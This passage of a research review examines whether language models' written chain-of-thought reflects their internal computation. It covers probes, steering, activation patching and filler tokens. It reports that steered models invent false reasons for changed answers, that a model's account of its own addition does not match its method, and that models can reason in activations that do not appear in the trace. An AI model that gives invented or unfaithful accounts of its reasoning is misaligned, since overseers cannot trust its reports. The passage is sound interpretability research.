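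Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the final colon. They averaged these activations over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for "no". They then scored new questions by how closely their activations aligned with the resulting direction. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so random guessing would give 0.5.

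The AUC was at least 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social questions, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport. It was lowest on logic, at 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning improved accuracy most on logic, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers in the trace.

Cox and colleagues then replaced the trace with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models could usually reach the same answer without the reasoning. The researchers also had GPT-5 make small edits to each trace so that it supported the opposite answer. On questions about anachronisms, these edits changed between 52% and 78% of the answers, depending on the model, even though those answers could be predicted almost perfectly in advance and rarely changed when the trace was replaced by the ellipsis.

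The models would rarely have written those misleading traces themselves, so their own reasoning may have made little difference to most of these answers. The experiment does rule out the stronger idea that once a model has an early answer, later reasoning has no effect. Cox and colleagues say the model holds its early answer "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn it.

### Steering the answer and inventing reasons

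To test whether the direction they had found affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used it as a steering vector, adding it to the activations at every token after the prompt. This often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length.

In some of the resulting traces, the models invented facts to support the new answer. The researchers call this confabulation. For example, a model that had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi now wrote that he is a basketball player. In other traces, the facts were right but the conclusion didn't follow from them, which the researchers call non-entailment. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

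In a random sample of 200 traces that a judge model had classified, 47 were confabulations and 40 were cases of non-entailment, but another 108 both contained false statements and reached a conclusion that didn't follow. One objection to the experiment is that steering simply damages the model's ability to reason. The researchers reply that random vectors reversed fewer answers and that confabulated arguments are coherent. The comparison with random vectors is good evidence, but the number of incoherent traces weakens the reply because it suggests that steering also did some general damage.

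Another objection is that steering may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Cox and colleagues reply that in cases of non-entailment the reasoning still supports the old answer, so it can't have caused the new one. However, they were still adding the steering vector when the model wrote its answer, and this may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". They accept this and take no position on whether steering changed an earlier commitment. An experiment that stopped steering just before the final sentence would help to settle the question.

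The results differed for gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model they tested. Its answers were harder to read in advance, except on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect compared with random vectors. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on the text of the trace. This is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards traces that lead to the right answer, but one failed steering method in one model is limited evidence.

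Steering had more effect on reasoning models in *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different kind of decision, whether to call an external tool. A linear probe predicted this choice with high confidence, sometimes before the first token of reasoning, and steering reversed between 7% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and the test. The traces often contained justifications for the new choice rather than objections to it. The prompt alone may be enough to decide whether to use a tool, but not to answer a problem with several steps.

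### Answers that the model works out in writing

Arithmetic gives a clearer test because researchers can choose problems whose answers the model is unlikely to recall. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote out the steps in a fixed format, first finding that B is 5, then that A is 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each token position and layer, so no single probe had to work across the whole trace.

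Before Qwen2.5-7B began its written reasoning, the best probe for A was right 17.9% of the time and the best probe for B was right 50.5% of the time. Both reached 100% during the reasoning. Each value usually became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it. The other eight models showed a similar pattern, with accuracy for A no higher than 26% before the reasoning began.

Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching, copying in activations from a run on a different problem. Patching the written working could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, but patching the question had little effect. Most of the influence came from recent steps. For example, the model calculated A from the place where it had just written that B was 5, not from the original equation for B.

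This is good evidence that the models used their written results. It doesn't rule out an early influence of the question on the working, because the researchers kept the text fixed while they patched and left that influence out of scope. The problems were also artificial, and examples in the prompt showed the models exactly how to set out the steps.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a similar pattern with ordinary school mathematics problems. Two Qwen2.5 models had to answer after each step of their own working. Of the problems they eventually got right, they could answer fewer than 5% correctly after one step.

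Kudo and colleagues argue that their results are compatible with those of Cox and colleagues. A model can often judge a statement about sport from facts it already has, but it usually can't add several numbers without intermediate steps. Cox and colleagues' probes also performed poorly on the logic questions, which do need such steps. The contrast between MMLU and GPQA in R1 fits the same explanation: the answer is readable early when the model can recall it and late when the model has to work it out.

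### What the probe may be reading

Boppana and colleagues call the probe's output the model's "belief" about the answer. But a probe might succeed for other reasons, such as detecting how hard the question is.

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, using activations from before it wrote anything. The probes were between 60% and 76.4% accurate on sets in which the model solved half the problems. To check whether the wording of the problem was enough to predict this, they trained BERT, an older language model, on the text alone. The probes were more accurate than BERT on all six combinations of model and dataset. On olympiad problems, for example, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached 76.4%, while BERT reached 69.1%.

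The researchers conclude that the activations contain information about the model's calculations. But BERT is much worse than Llama at interpreting text, so the activations could simply contain a better estimate of the problem's difficulty. And a model can be likely to succeed without yet having the answer. When the researchers stopped Llama halfway through its trace and asked for its answer, it matched the full run's answer in only 28% to 42% of cases. On the olympiad problems, only 57% of answers matched even after 99% of the trace. This suggests that the instruction to stop also disrupted the model, so forced answering can miss an answer the model has already found.

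Question difficulty can't explain Boppana and colleagues' main result, because a probe can't predict whether the answer is A, B, C or D from how easy the question is. Difficulty could, however, help to explain when the probe's confidence is high.

The possibility that the probe detects only a likely guess is harder to rule out. The researchers trained it to predict the final answer, so it learns to use anything that usually correlates with that answer, including a first impression the model hasn't checked. Their best evidence that it detects more than a guess is that its confidence was well calibrated and that the model backtracked less when that confidence was high, but a good first guess would produce both results. Even a well-calibrated probe should be wrong about one time in 20 when it is 95% confident.

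Cox and colleagues respond to a similar doubt by dropping the idea that the model has a feature for "my answer is A". They think their probes detect general concepts such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", which determine the answer given a particular question. This claim is more modest than saying the model has made a decision, and it fits their evidence better.

A probe may also be detecting the word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with artificial problems in which Qwen3.5-4B had to choose between several candidates. At the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe trained to predict the next candidate the model would name was right 96.6% of the time. A probe of the same design, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right 22.1% of the time, against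 18.6% by chance. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens beforehand to 85.7% one token beforehand.

Han and colleagues found the opposite when they tested the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on MMLU, using an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. Even before the trace referred to any option by letter, the probe for the final answer was 40 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the most common letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. This is strong evidence that such a probe reads something about the model's own answer rather than solving the question itself.

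Han and colleagues can't say why the two results differ, because they changed the model, questions, probe and positions together. One reason may be that the artificial problems have to be worked out, whereas many MMLU answers need only be recalled. They also stress that being able to read the final answer early doesn't show when the model committed to it.

### Whether the later text matters

To find out whether the later text is redundant, researchers have to examine its effect on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three reasoning models to answer after each sentence of their traces and recorded their confidence. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on mathematics problems, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence that produces this rise the commitment boundary. Confidence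 stayed high after that sentence, although the models often kept expressing doubt and checking their work.

A sudden rise in each trace is compatible with the gradual improvement that other studies report. If the rise comes at a different point in each trace, accuracy averaged across traces will increase smoothly.

The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. But Scalena and colleagues left out questions that a model could answer correctly without a trace. This would have removed many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning, so both conclusions may be correct for the questions each study used.

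*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports similar results for five models, which wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after a trial answer first matched the final one. This measure can make a model seem to settle earlier than it did, because it counts from the first match even if that was a lucky guess that the model abandoned and later returned to.

Scalena and colleagues tested the effect of the later text more directly by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 problems. They either altered numbers after the boundary and kept the whole trace, or cut the trace at the boundary and altered numbers before it. When they altered 20% of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs with changes after the boundary and 61% of runs with changes before it. When they altered half the numbers, it stayed the same in 72% and 27% of runs, respectively.

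The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the later text still has an effect, since altering half of its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers. Forced answering also has limits because, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge, asking a model for an answer can push it to commit to one when it would otherwise have kept reasoning.

More fundamentally, this measure makes a successful check look redundant. If a model checks a correct answer and finds nothing wrong, its confidence stays the same, even though the check could have changed the answer if there had been a mistake. Testing this requires inserting an error before the check and letting the model continue. Scalena and colleagues instead made the model answer immediately after the altered text. Von Recum and colleagues let models continue after inserting errors into their traces, and the models usually recovered.

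## What the activations represent while the model reasons

A probe that predicts a model's final answer reveals little about how the model reaches it. To explain that, researchers need to know what the activations contain as the model reasons, such as the numbers in a sum, the rules of a puzzle or the kind of step it is carrying out. They call these contents representations, but they use the word for both weak and strong findings.

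### Three standards for a representation

Suppose that a puzzle uses the word "attack" to mean picking up a block. A researcher who claims that a model represents this meaning might have shown any of three things:

- **Decodable:** a probe can tell from the activations at the word "attack" that it means picking up.
- **Used:** changing that part of the activations changes what the model does with the block.
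- **Adaptive:** the activations move from the word's ordinary meaning towards the puzzle's meaning as the model works out the rules, and the model uses the new version.

Each standard is stricter than the one before it. In Karim and colleagues' small models, a probe could often recover the right word when the model gave the wrong one, which shows that a model can fail to use information that a probe can decode. Activations can also change during a trace without the model using the change, so tracking them over time is not enough to show that a representation is adaptive.

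### How a model adds 36 and 59

Simple addition provides one of the clearest examples of representations that a model uses. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced the features that led it to answer 95. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method and the experiments that tested the result. In simplified form, the model works along two paths at once:

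1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding such numbers, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. The two results combine. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

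The features that combine two numbers work like entries in a lookup table, and the model needs something like them because of how features compute. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect that two numbers add up to 5, with the first number a contributing u(a) to the total and the second number b contributing v(b). Then

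[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If a feature's total input passes the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also pass for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so the feature would respond to at least one pair that doesn't add up to 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of digits provide.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by reversing the activations of one group of features at a time. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The size path still gave the correct tens digit, but the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for approximate size disrupted the size path but not the last-digit path. However, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the account is incomplete.

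The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text with no plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature represents an operation and not just the appearance of an arithmetic question. These representations clearly meet the standard of use. They also vary with the numbers in the question, but the experiments don't show whether they develop over a long trace.

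Lindsey and colleagues found the same features in the conversation where the model was asked how it got 95 and described the school method of carrying digits. This description is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5, but it estimates the total instead of carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to add and to explain addition through different processes, and that the explanations imitate those in the training data.

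### Why the method explains one token at a time

The account of 36 + 59 comes from an attribution graph, which is a map of how features contributed to one output token. The researchers build it as follows:

1. They train a substitute for the network's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, which has a dictionary of features like that of a sparse autoencoder. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million.
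2. They run the original model on one prompt and record its attention weights, which stay fixed from then on. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, they add an error term to make up the difference.
3. They choose an output token and work backwards from it. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. An earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by the strength of its connection.
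4. They remove the parts that contribute least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and costs about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.
5. They label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting account by intervening on the original model.

The graph covers a single forward pass and treats all the text before it as given. In a long trace, the model wrote most of that text itself, over thousands of earlier passes, with a token sampled at random after each one. In the 17 × 24 example, a graph for the final answer might show the model copying 408 from the line above. Explaining why the model multiplied again would take another graph, for the word "Wait", and explaining the new calculation would take several more.

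The graphs also grow with the length of the text, and even short prompts can produce millions of connections. Responses in Bogdan and colleagues' experiments averaged 4,208 tokens. With about a hundred features active at each token, a graph for the last token of a response that long would start with around 420,000 active features.

Fixing the attention weights also means that the graph shows what information the attention heads moved, but not why they took it from a particular position. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because it retrieved the letter B, but not how it identified 1945 as the right option. This gap probably matters even more in reasoning traces, because the model keeps going back to results it has already written.

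The substitute can also reach the same output as the original model through different internal steps. When the researchers made the same change to both, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. Researchers can sometimes explain a step in as much detail as in the addition example, but that example may not be typical.

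### Telling one kind of step from another

Researchers who study whole traces usually look for patterns across many passages instead of tracing individual connections. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked whether activations distinguish eight operations in mathematical reasoning, including breaking a problem into parts, recalling a formula, making a deduction, rearranging an equation and doing arithmetic.

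The researchers collected 500 to 700 correct responses per dataset from each of three models and had GPT-5 divide the traces into passages and label each one. GPT-5's label matched the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled passages, so a fair number of the labels are debatable. For each operation, they then found a direction by subtracting average activations, as Cox and colleagues did for "yes" and "no" answers, and scored new passages by how closely their activations aligned with it. The directions separated the operations well, especially in the middle layers.

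A classifier could succeed at this without detecting any operation, because arithmetic contains many digits, recalled formulas tend to follow phrases such as "the formula for", and final answers come at the end. Jeong and colleagues therefore trained other classifiers on only the words of each passage or only its position. The table gives the average AUC.

| Information available to the classifier | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-31B |
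| --- | --- | --- |
| Position in the trace | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Activations | 0.937 | 0.899 |

A classifier can identify the reasoning operation fairly well from the words alone, but it does better with the activations. This was also true for Qwen2.5-7B, though by a smaller margin of 0.041. Further tests used passages chosen to mislead a classifier that relied on wording or position. For Qwen3-8B, the activation classifier still had an AUC of 0.919 on passages containing words typical of a different operation, and between 0.916 and 0.973 on passages from similar positions in the trace. The activations for the same word also differed according to the operation around it. They were mixed together in the early layers and separated in the middle and later ones.

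These controls make it unlikely that the probe detects only typical words or positions. But the text classifiers were weak baselines because they counted words and ignored their order. A modern language model trained on the same labels might match the probe using text alone. Activations also contain information from earlier in the trace, which can make the next operation easy to guess. For example, a model that has just written "we need the area of a circle" will probably recall a formula next.

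Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it, and its alignment with the right operation fell. They correctly conclude that the earlier text has a causal effect on the activations. They call their work mainly diagnostic because they did not test whether the activations then affect what the model does. By the standards above, the operations are decodable.

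The probe also worked on steps the model got wrong. In traces with wrong final answers, the AUC was 0.955 for passages containing a factual error and 0.971 for comparable passages without one. This suggests that what the directions capture has more to do with the kind of step the model is attempting than with whether the step is correct.

*Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models* describes a similar project that does include interventions. The researchers grouped activations into clusters, had a language model label the matching passages, and derived vectors for basic operations from the clusters. They then added these vectors to the activations and measured the effect on the reasoning steps and on performance, in tasks such as finding a route through a graph. Researchers could test whether a model uses the direction Jeong and colleagues found for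 recalling a formula by adding it in the same way and checking whether the model then recalls one.

### Whether the text or the extra computation improves the activations

A long trace might improve the activations because it allows more computation or because of the text's content. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations against each other in *Reasoning as State Transition*.

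They trained probes to predict the correct answer to a question, whereas Boppana and colleagues' probes predicted the answer the model would give. The questions came from logic puzzles, chains of deductions and mathematics, all converted to true-or-false or multiple-choice form. The probes were almost linear but could make small adjustments to the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. To check that the probes weren't solving the problems themselves, the researchers also trained probes on a network with random weights.

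On the hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, the probe on the base model Qwen2.5-7B was 60% accurate before the model had written anything, compared with 52% for the random network. On the hardest true-or-false deductions, the accuracies were 92% and 52%. But on the easier multiple-choice deductions, the probe on the random network reached 55% to 57%, where guessing would give 25%, so some of the probe's success on those questions came from training the probe.

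Later training hardly improved the probe's accuracy before the model began writing. On the hardest true-or-false puzzles, the best of the later models scored 30 percentage points higher than the base model in its written answers, but the probe's accuracy before writing was only 2 points higher. During the trace, the probe's accuracy rose on the puzzles and the mathematics, and it rose most for strong reasoning models. It stayed roughly level on factual questions and tended to fall on deductions that the probe had got right from the start.

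To find out why, Zhang and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B a question followed by different kinds of text. Some of it was real reasoning, written by the model itself, its base model or a reasoning model distilled from R1. The rest provided extra computation without relevant reasoning:

- rows of dots as long as the model's own trace
- a trace of the same length about a different problem
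- up to five repetitions of the question

None of these three substitutes improved the probe's accuracy. When the model read another model's trace, its activations came to resemble the other model's. Traces from the full R1 even improved the base model's activations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the change comes mainly from the meaning of the text, and much less from extra computation or differences between the models.

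The experiment is good evidence that extra passes alone are not enough, at least for these models. Barez and colleagues cite cases in which dots did help, but a model may have to learn to use them. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model uses the meaning of the steps, because a trace about the right problem usually contains partial results and, towards the end, the answer. A probe could become more accurate just because the answer is now in the text. Giving the model only the conclusion of each trace, or the full reasoning with the conclusions removed, would help separate these explanations.

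The same problem affects another of Zhang and colleagues' findings. In the model distilled from R1, the probe's estimate of whether the model would get a mathematics question right had an AUC of 0.57 before the trace, only slightly better than guessing, and 0.90 after it. They infer that the model works out the solution as it writes, instead of expressing one it already had. That fits Kudo and colleagues' results on arithmetic, but the low AUC before the trace doesn't rule out that the model has some early idea of the answer that the probe misses.

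Sun, Dong and colleagues report a compatible pattern in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*. Activations in correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems follow similar paths during the early steps and separate late in the trace. Both studies show that the information researchers can decode from the activations changes as the model writes, but they do not show that the model uses this information.

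### Words that take on new meanings

Puzzles with disguised vocabulary allow a more direct test, because the model has to learn what familiar words now mean. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks using four actions. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but replaces the words. In one version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast".

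*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studies how the reasoning model QwQ-32B handles these puzzles. The model solved 96% of 300 ordinary four-block puzzles but only about a third of them in the "attack" version, where its traces averaged about 16,000 tokens instead of 3,600. The researchers made 14 more sets of names. The model did worst, at 5%, when the actions all came from gardening ("plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune"), perhaps because the words formed a coherent story that was hard to ignore. It did best, at 65%, when the names were random strings, but the researchers left that version out of the main analysis because the model recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld.

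To track the meaning of an action, the researchers averaged the activations at its name over a short stretch of many traces. They then subtracted the average for all the actions to remove what the actions had in common. If "attack" in one version and "illuminate" in another both come to mean picking up a block, their vectors should become more alike.

The vectors for matching actions grew more similar until about 7,000 tokens into the trace, around when the model typically stopped examining single actions and began combining them into plans. The vectors for different actions moved apart. The vectors in ordinary Blocksworld traces also moved towards those from the disguised puzzles, so the change isn't only an adjustment to misleading words.

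When QwQ's base model processed the same traces, its activations changed in much the same way, though a little more slowly, so the change does not depend on reasoning training either. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that language models can generally adapt in this way, and that reasoning models benefit because they generate the long text that makes it possible. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a good trace improves even a base model's activations.

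The researchers then tested whether the refined vectors help the model solve puzzles. They took vectors from about 7,000 tokens into successful traces and mixed them into new traces much earlier, wherever an action or a property of the blocks appeared between tokens 1,500 and 2,500:

h′ = ⅔ · h + ⅓ · v

Here h is the original activation and v is the refined vector. They rescaled the result to the length of h, so the intervention changed only the activation's direction. Some refined vectors came from the same version of the puzzle. Others were averaged across all versions, which should keep the meaning of an action and cancel out the word used for it.

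In the "attack" version, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 44%, but that was the best result from four layers in one of the most responsive versions. Averaged over 14 versions, the vectors that combined all the names raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points at layer 20 and 1.4 points at layer 40. Random vectors at layer 20 lowered it by 0.4 points. Three of the eight average gains from refined vectors were statistically significant individually, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for eight comparisons.

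Giving each action the wrong refined vector is a stricter control than adding random noise. On a smaller set of puzzles, this lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the vectors carry the meanings of particular actions. But from layer 30 onward, the mismatched vectors helped about as much as the matching ones. The gain at layer 40 may therefore come from something all the vectors share, such as a general sign that the model is well into the problem.

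Two more experiments suggest that the model uses these meanings. Subtracting the refined vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. The model also did better when the researchers replaced the activations at the names with averaged vectors for the right actions than with vectors for the wrong ones. But it still kept reasonable accuracy when they used the same vector for every action. Much of what the model needs must therefore be available elsewhere, perhaps at the surrounding words or in layers that the intervention did not reach.

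This study comes closest to showing an adaptive representation in a long trace. It provides strong evidence that the activations adapt, and the same pattern appears in several other models. There is consistent but weak evidence that the model relies on the adapted version, with an average gain of 1.8 points, or fewer than two extra puzzles in a hundred. This refinement may therefore explain only a small part of how QwQ solves the puzzles.

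### Features that respond to typical words

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to look for features of reasoning itself, as well as to compare reasoning models with their base models.

In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) used sparse features to study how two small base models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, process school mathematics problems. They ran each problem with two prompts, one with three worked examples before the problem and one with only the problem. They recorded the layer 2 activations at the last token of each prompt, converted them into sparse features, and copied some of the features from the run with examples into the run without them. This significantly raised the probability of the correct answer in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in Pythia-70M.

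The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes the reasoning of sufficiently large models more faithful, but their experiment doesn't support that. They took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the results can't show whether its written steps matched its computation. The copied features might encode only the fact that the prompt contained worked solutions. The researchers also trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt. A feature in one autoencoder may have no counterpart in the other, so copying features between them could mix unrelated ones.

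Two of the researchers' own measurements are further reasons for caution. Copying randomly chosen features also helped, which they take to mean that the useful information is spread widely. If so, the individual features explain little. They also had a language model describe each feature and checked how well the description predicted the feature's activity. In the larger model, the average correlation was 0.056 with worked examples and −0.013 without them. The difference was statistically significant, but both values are so close to zero that the descriptions were nearly useless.

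In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined a more common method, which looks for features that are more active in reasoning traces than in other text. Such a feature might detect reasoning, or it might just detect words like "Wait" and "Let". They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they picked the 100 features whose average activity differed most, in standard deviations, between the two kinds of text.

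For every feature, the researchers then found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became active, depending on the combination. For the features that passed this test by staying inactive, a language model guessed what activated them and tried to write counterexamples. It produced text that activated the features but contained no reasoning, as well as paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them, and no feature passed every test.

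Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. They treat an activation during reasoning as the sum of a fixed part, such as the trace of a typical word, and a part that varies because people and models can express the same reasoning in many ways. The variable part is spread evenly over many directions. Training penalizes a common kind of sparse autoencoder for every feature it activates. In the simplest case, this penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the activation along each direction and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero.

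Suppose the fixed part, which represents the typical word, has length 1 along one direction. The variable part has the same overall strength but is spread over 100 other directions, so its typical size along each is 0.1. If the autoencoder's penalty subtracts 0.2 along every direction, the fixed part shrinks to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its strength, measured by squared length. About 95% of the variable part's values become zero, and it keeps only about 1% of its strength.

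This account of how the method can go wrong is plausible, but Ma and colleagues present it only to motivate their tests. Real reasoning may not vary evenly in all directions. If it consists of a limited number of recurring operations, with only a few happening at once, a sparse autoencoder should be well suited to finding them.

Their definition of a reasoning feature is also strict, because it requires the feature to stay active when a paraphrase keeps the logical content. But von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing a trace in more confident language made models reason less and lowered their accuracy. A feature that tracks doubt, for example, should become less active after such a paraphrase. A feature that responds to a single word, such as "Wait", could also contribute to reasoning by helping to cause a second attempt, as the word itself did in Venhoff and Arcuschin's base model.

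In a small study, Ma and colleagues tried steering with some of these features and found little effect on test scores. Their results are strong evidence that a difference in activity between two kinds of text isn't enough to identify a reasoning feature. The results don't rule out features for narrower operations, such as adding 6 and 9. "Reasoning" covers so many different activities that there may be no single feature for it. When a claim is about one operation, researchers have a specific change to look for when they intervene.

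## Reasoning that is never written down

Unwritten reasoning consists of steps that a model carries out in its activations and never puts into text. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. People can't check such steps by reading the model's written reasoning, so the value of written reasoning depends partly on how much the model can do without it.

### Why writing helps

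The activation at one layer depends only on activations from the layer below, at the same token and earlier ones. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the calculation has to move up through the network and finish by the top layer. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 48 layers, so a single pass allows at most 48 such steps in a row, or 96 if attention and the MLP count as separate steps.

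Writing a token removes this limit, because the token enters the bottom layer on the next pass. The longest possible chain of dependent steps is then

number of layers × number of passes

For the average response of 4,208 tokens in Bogdan and colleagues' experiments, this comes to about 202,000. However, only the chosen token goes back to the bottom layer. In gpt-oss-120b, choosing one token out of 201,088 conveys at most log₂(201,088) ≈ 17.6 bits of information, whereas an activation contains 2,880 numbers. If a calculation is too long for one pass, the model has to put intermediate results into tokens to continue it. Emmons and colleagues therefore expect hard tasks to leave evidence in the trace, although a reader may not understand it.

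It is hard to work out how much reasoning a limited number of layers allows. One layer can do many independent things at once, as when Haiku estimated the size of a sum while finding its last digit. A model that has memorised the answer to 17 × 24 needs no multiplication steps, but recalling a fact may take several layers. A model may therefore be able to solve a problem with 100 separate parts in one pass, but probably not one with 100 steps that each depend on the one before, unless it has found a shortcut.

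Complexity theory supports this distinction. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain that a transformer, the kind of neural network used in these models, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it has to answer immediately. A circuit for one of these problems needs only a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and its size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Finding out whether a path connects two points in a large network and working out the combined effect of a long series of shuffles are both thought to be outside this class. A transformer can solve such problems with a long enough chain of thought. But the theory describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so we can't use it to work out how large a problem a particular model can solve without writing out its reasoning.

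### What meaningless tokens can add

To separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of written steps, researchers can put filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The network computes new activations for every dot, so it can do more computation in parallel. But the dots are the same whatever the network computes, so they can't carry a result back to the bottom layer to allow a longer sequence of steps. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with filler is still limited to TC⁰, provided the amount of filler grows no faster than a power of the input's length.

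The main experiment used a puzzle that benefits from this extra width. The input is a list of digit pairs, such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and the model has to determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in both positions. Here 75, 22 and 13 do, because their first digits add up to 10, as do their second digits. At each dot, the model can add two of the inputs, and in the next layer it can look for a third that completes the sum. At the final token, it can check whether it found one at any dot. A small four-layer model reached 100% accuracy with the filler dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps.

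The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the puzzle into independent sums. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones were not enough. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had shown no benefit from filler, and Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to gain from it.

Some newer models do gain from it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open-weight models, neither of which had been trained for written reasoning with reinforcement learning. One task was to recall two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. Another was to recall a name and give its last letter. The third was to work through a chain of equations in which each value depended on an earlier one.

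| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of two facts | 21.1% | 24.1% | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Last letter of a name | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Chain of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, because those tokens can't attend to later text. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones. Qwen 3 480B, despite its size, improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, rows of dots didn't make the right answer any easier to decode.

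Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the models computed at the dots. This method converts an activation from an earlier layer into token scores, as if the network ended there. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first fact was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were still readable but the sum was missing, which suggests the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

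When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working for the chain of equations, each value became readable just before the model wrote it. With dots as filler instead, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as in a single pass without filler, but were spread over many positions. The argument about depth predicts this, since the dots give the model more room for the same short chain of steps.

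Brauer and colleagues also copied the information that attention heads read from the dots from one question to another. Both questions asked the model to add the same number, but to different facts. With 100 dots, the answer to the first question rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots therefore carry information that affects the answer, but the model probably also gets the fact directly from the second question, which the researchers left unchanged.

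### How much models solve without a trace

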